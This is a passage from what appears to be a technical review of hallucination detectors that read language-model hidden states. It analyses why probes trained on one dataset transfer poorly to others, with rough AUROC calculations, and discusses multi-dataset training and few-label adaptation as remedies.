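ReDeEP's score is not a failure of transfer, because it also scored 0.516 when Dubanowska and colleagues evaluated it directly on SQuAD. Its results on Dolly, another set of responses based on documents, are a clearer case of failed transfer. With Llama-3-8B, ReDeEP scored 0.622 on Dolly with settings tuned on Dolly, and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

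The AUROCs of the linear probes and random forests may be too low. They usually match the detectors' average recall, which is the mean of the shares of hallucinated and correct answers classified correctly. This happens when AUROC is computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of the underlying scores. Those scores often shift on new data, as SAPLMA's did on sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote. If they are all above the cut-off, the detector flags every answer and its AUROC computed this way is exactly 0.5, even if the scores rank the answers perfectly.

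This seems to have happened with the autoencoder probes. After training on SQuAD, they flagged every response in all three RAGTruth tasks and scored exactly 0.500 each time. SAPLMA's AUROC of 0.552 does not follow this pattern, so it is better evidence that the ranking itself failed to transfer.

The meaning of the labels also changes. A SQuAD answer is a few words long and either matches the reference or doesn't, while a RAGTruth response may run to several paragraphs and counts as hallucinated if one phrase is unsupported. A detector could therefore do well on one dataset without doing well on the other.

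### Why a direction does not carry over

Lee and colleagues give a more detailed explanation. For each data set, they computed the mean shift, which is the vector from the average correct answer to the average hallucinated one. The mean shifts of different data sets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12, or an angle of about 83 degrees.

The agreement is small but probably not accidental, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about ±0.016. The data sets therefore seem to share a little of the signal.

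A rough calculation shows what this does to a detector. Suppose that hidden states within each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. If the two averages lie d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. In Lee and colleagues' main test, the mean shift alone had an average AUROC of 0.834, which corresponds to d = 1.37. A direction borrowed from another data set, with a cosine of 0.12, picks up only 0.12 × 1.37 = 0.16 standard deviations of that distance. The AUROC drops to 0.55.

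The figure is only a rough guide because real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, but it is close to CLAP's scores on questions about cities and SAPLMA's on SQuAD. A detector can work well when trained and tested on either of two data sets and still be nearly useless when trained on one and tested on the other.

Using more layers doesn't necessarily help. If the directions differ across data sets at every layer, a detector that combines 32 layers relies on 32 directions that transfer poorly. The detector could still gain if the directions are more consistent at some layers than at others, but there is no way to identify those layers from its training data.

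The cosine may be low because language models represent errors in dialogue differently from errors about common misconceptions. It may also be low because one shared signal is mixed with different clues in each data set, such as the length and style of the wrong answers. The cosine alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### From supplied answers to the model's own

Lee and colleagues also tested their direction, which they had found using supplied answers, on answers the model wrote itself. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The pilot was too small for that difference to mean much, but the direction clearly no longer gave a strong signal.

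This kind of transfer matters more than most because a detector in use has to judge the model's own answers. A probe may detect a conflict when the model reads someone else's wrong answer, but that conflict can be absent when the model writes the wrong answer itself.

Detectors trained on supplied text don't always fail on text the model generates. Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA on supplied sentences, and its layer-28 version still ranked OPT-6.7b's own sentences with an AUROC of 0.76. The generated sentences were short factual statements much like those in the training data, so keeping the format and subject matter similar may preserve some of the signal. No published result isolates the effect of switching from supplied to generated text for any of the cross-layer detectors in this section. The high scores of HD-NDEs and LayerMix on supplied answers are therefore weak evidence of how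 they would perform on a model's own answers.

### Training on several data sets

One remedy is to train on many kinds of data, so that the detector can't rely on the peculiarities of one. How well this works should depend on why the cosine is low. If models represent different errors differently, adding datasets helps only if one of them resembles the target. If a shared signal is mixed with clues specific to each dataset, averaging over datasets should make the signal clearer.

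The second case is easy to work through. Suppose that every mean shift has length 1 and consists of a common part and a part of its own, all at right angles to one another. A cosine of 0.12 between data sets then means that the common part makes up 12% of the squared length. Averaging the shifts from n data sets keeps the common part and shrinks the rest, so the average has a cosine with the shift in a new data set of

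cosine = 0.12 / √(0.12 + 0.88/n)

| Training data sets | Cosine with a new data set | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 0.35 | 0.63 |

The AUROCs use the same assumptions as before. Under this model, training on more benchmarks raises the AUROC slowly and never brings it close to the 0.834 of a detector trained on the target dataset. A more careful classifier or training data chosen to resemble the target could do better.

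Bhatnagar and colleagues report that DRIFT did well on all four data sets when trained on all of them together. They take this as a sign that it learned features that don't depend on the data set. But the training data included examples from all four, so this wasn't a transfer test. A large enough detector could learn four separate patterns and use whichever one fits the question. Training on three data sets and testing on the fourth would have tested their claim.

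Joint training on several datasets has had mixed results, even when the target dataset is one of them. It slightly improved ACT-ViT in Bar-Shalom and colleagues' tests but made it worse in tests by Sharma and colleagues.

### Labelling a few answers from the new data

The other remedy is to collect some labelled answers from the setting where the detector will be used. The simplest way to use them is to choose a new cut-off, as Azaria and Mitchell did for SAPLMA. But a new cut-off doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't raise an AUROC that has fallen to 0.55.

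To adapt LLM Factoscope to new data, He and colleagues suggest adding labelled examples of that data to its support set of known answers, while keeping the network's parameters frozen. If right and wrong answers still form separate clusters in the network's embedding but in new places, a few labelled examples would show which cluster is which, and could even correct a detector whose predictions have flipped. If the clusters overlap, more examples won't help, because the frozen network no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

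He et al. do not report testing this on a missing relation. They varied the support set from 50 to 250 examples with Llama 2 and found little effect on accuracy, but that experiment does not appear to have included new types of fact.

Training a new probe may be just as easy as reusing an old one, since about 250 labelled answers brought Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes close to their best scores on TruthfulQA. A larger detector such as CLAP, with around a million parameters, would probably need more labels to adapt, which is a disadvantage if each new use requires new labels.

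A small sample is enough for a basic check. With 50 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, the AUROC of a useless detector has a standard error of about 0.06. A score of 0.80 would be convincing evidence that the detector works on the new data, while a score of 0.57 could easily be due to chance.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend making the task narrower instead. A detector could be trained to judge only whether the model has learned about the person or place in question, or only whether its answer draws on the supplied document or on what it learned in training. Unlike "hallucination", these labels would mean the same thing in every data set. But a narrower detector would cover fewer kinds of error. For example, one that detects unfamiliar names would miss errors about well-known ones.
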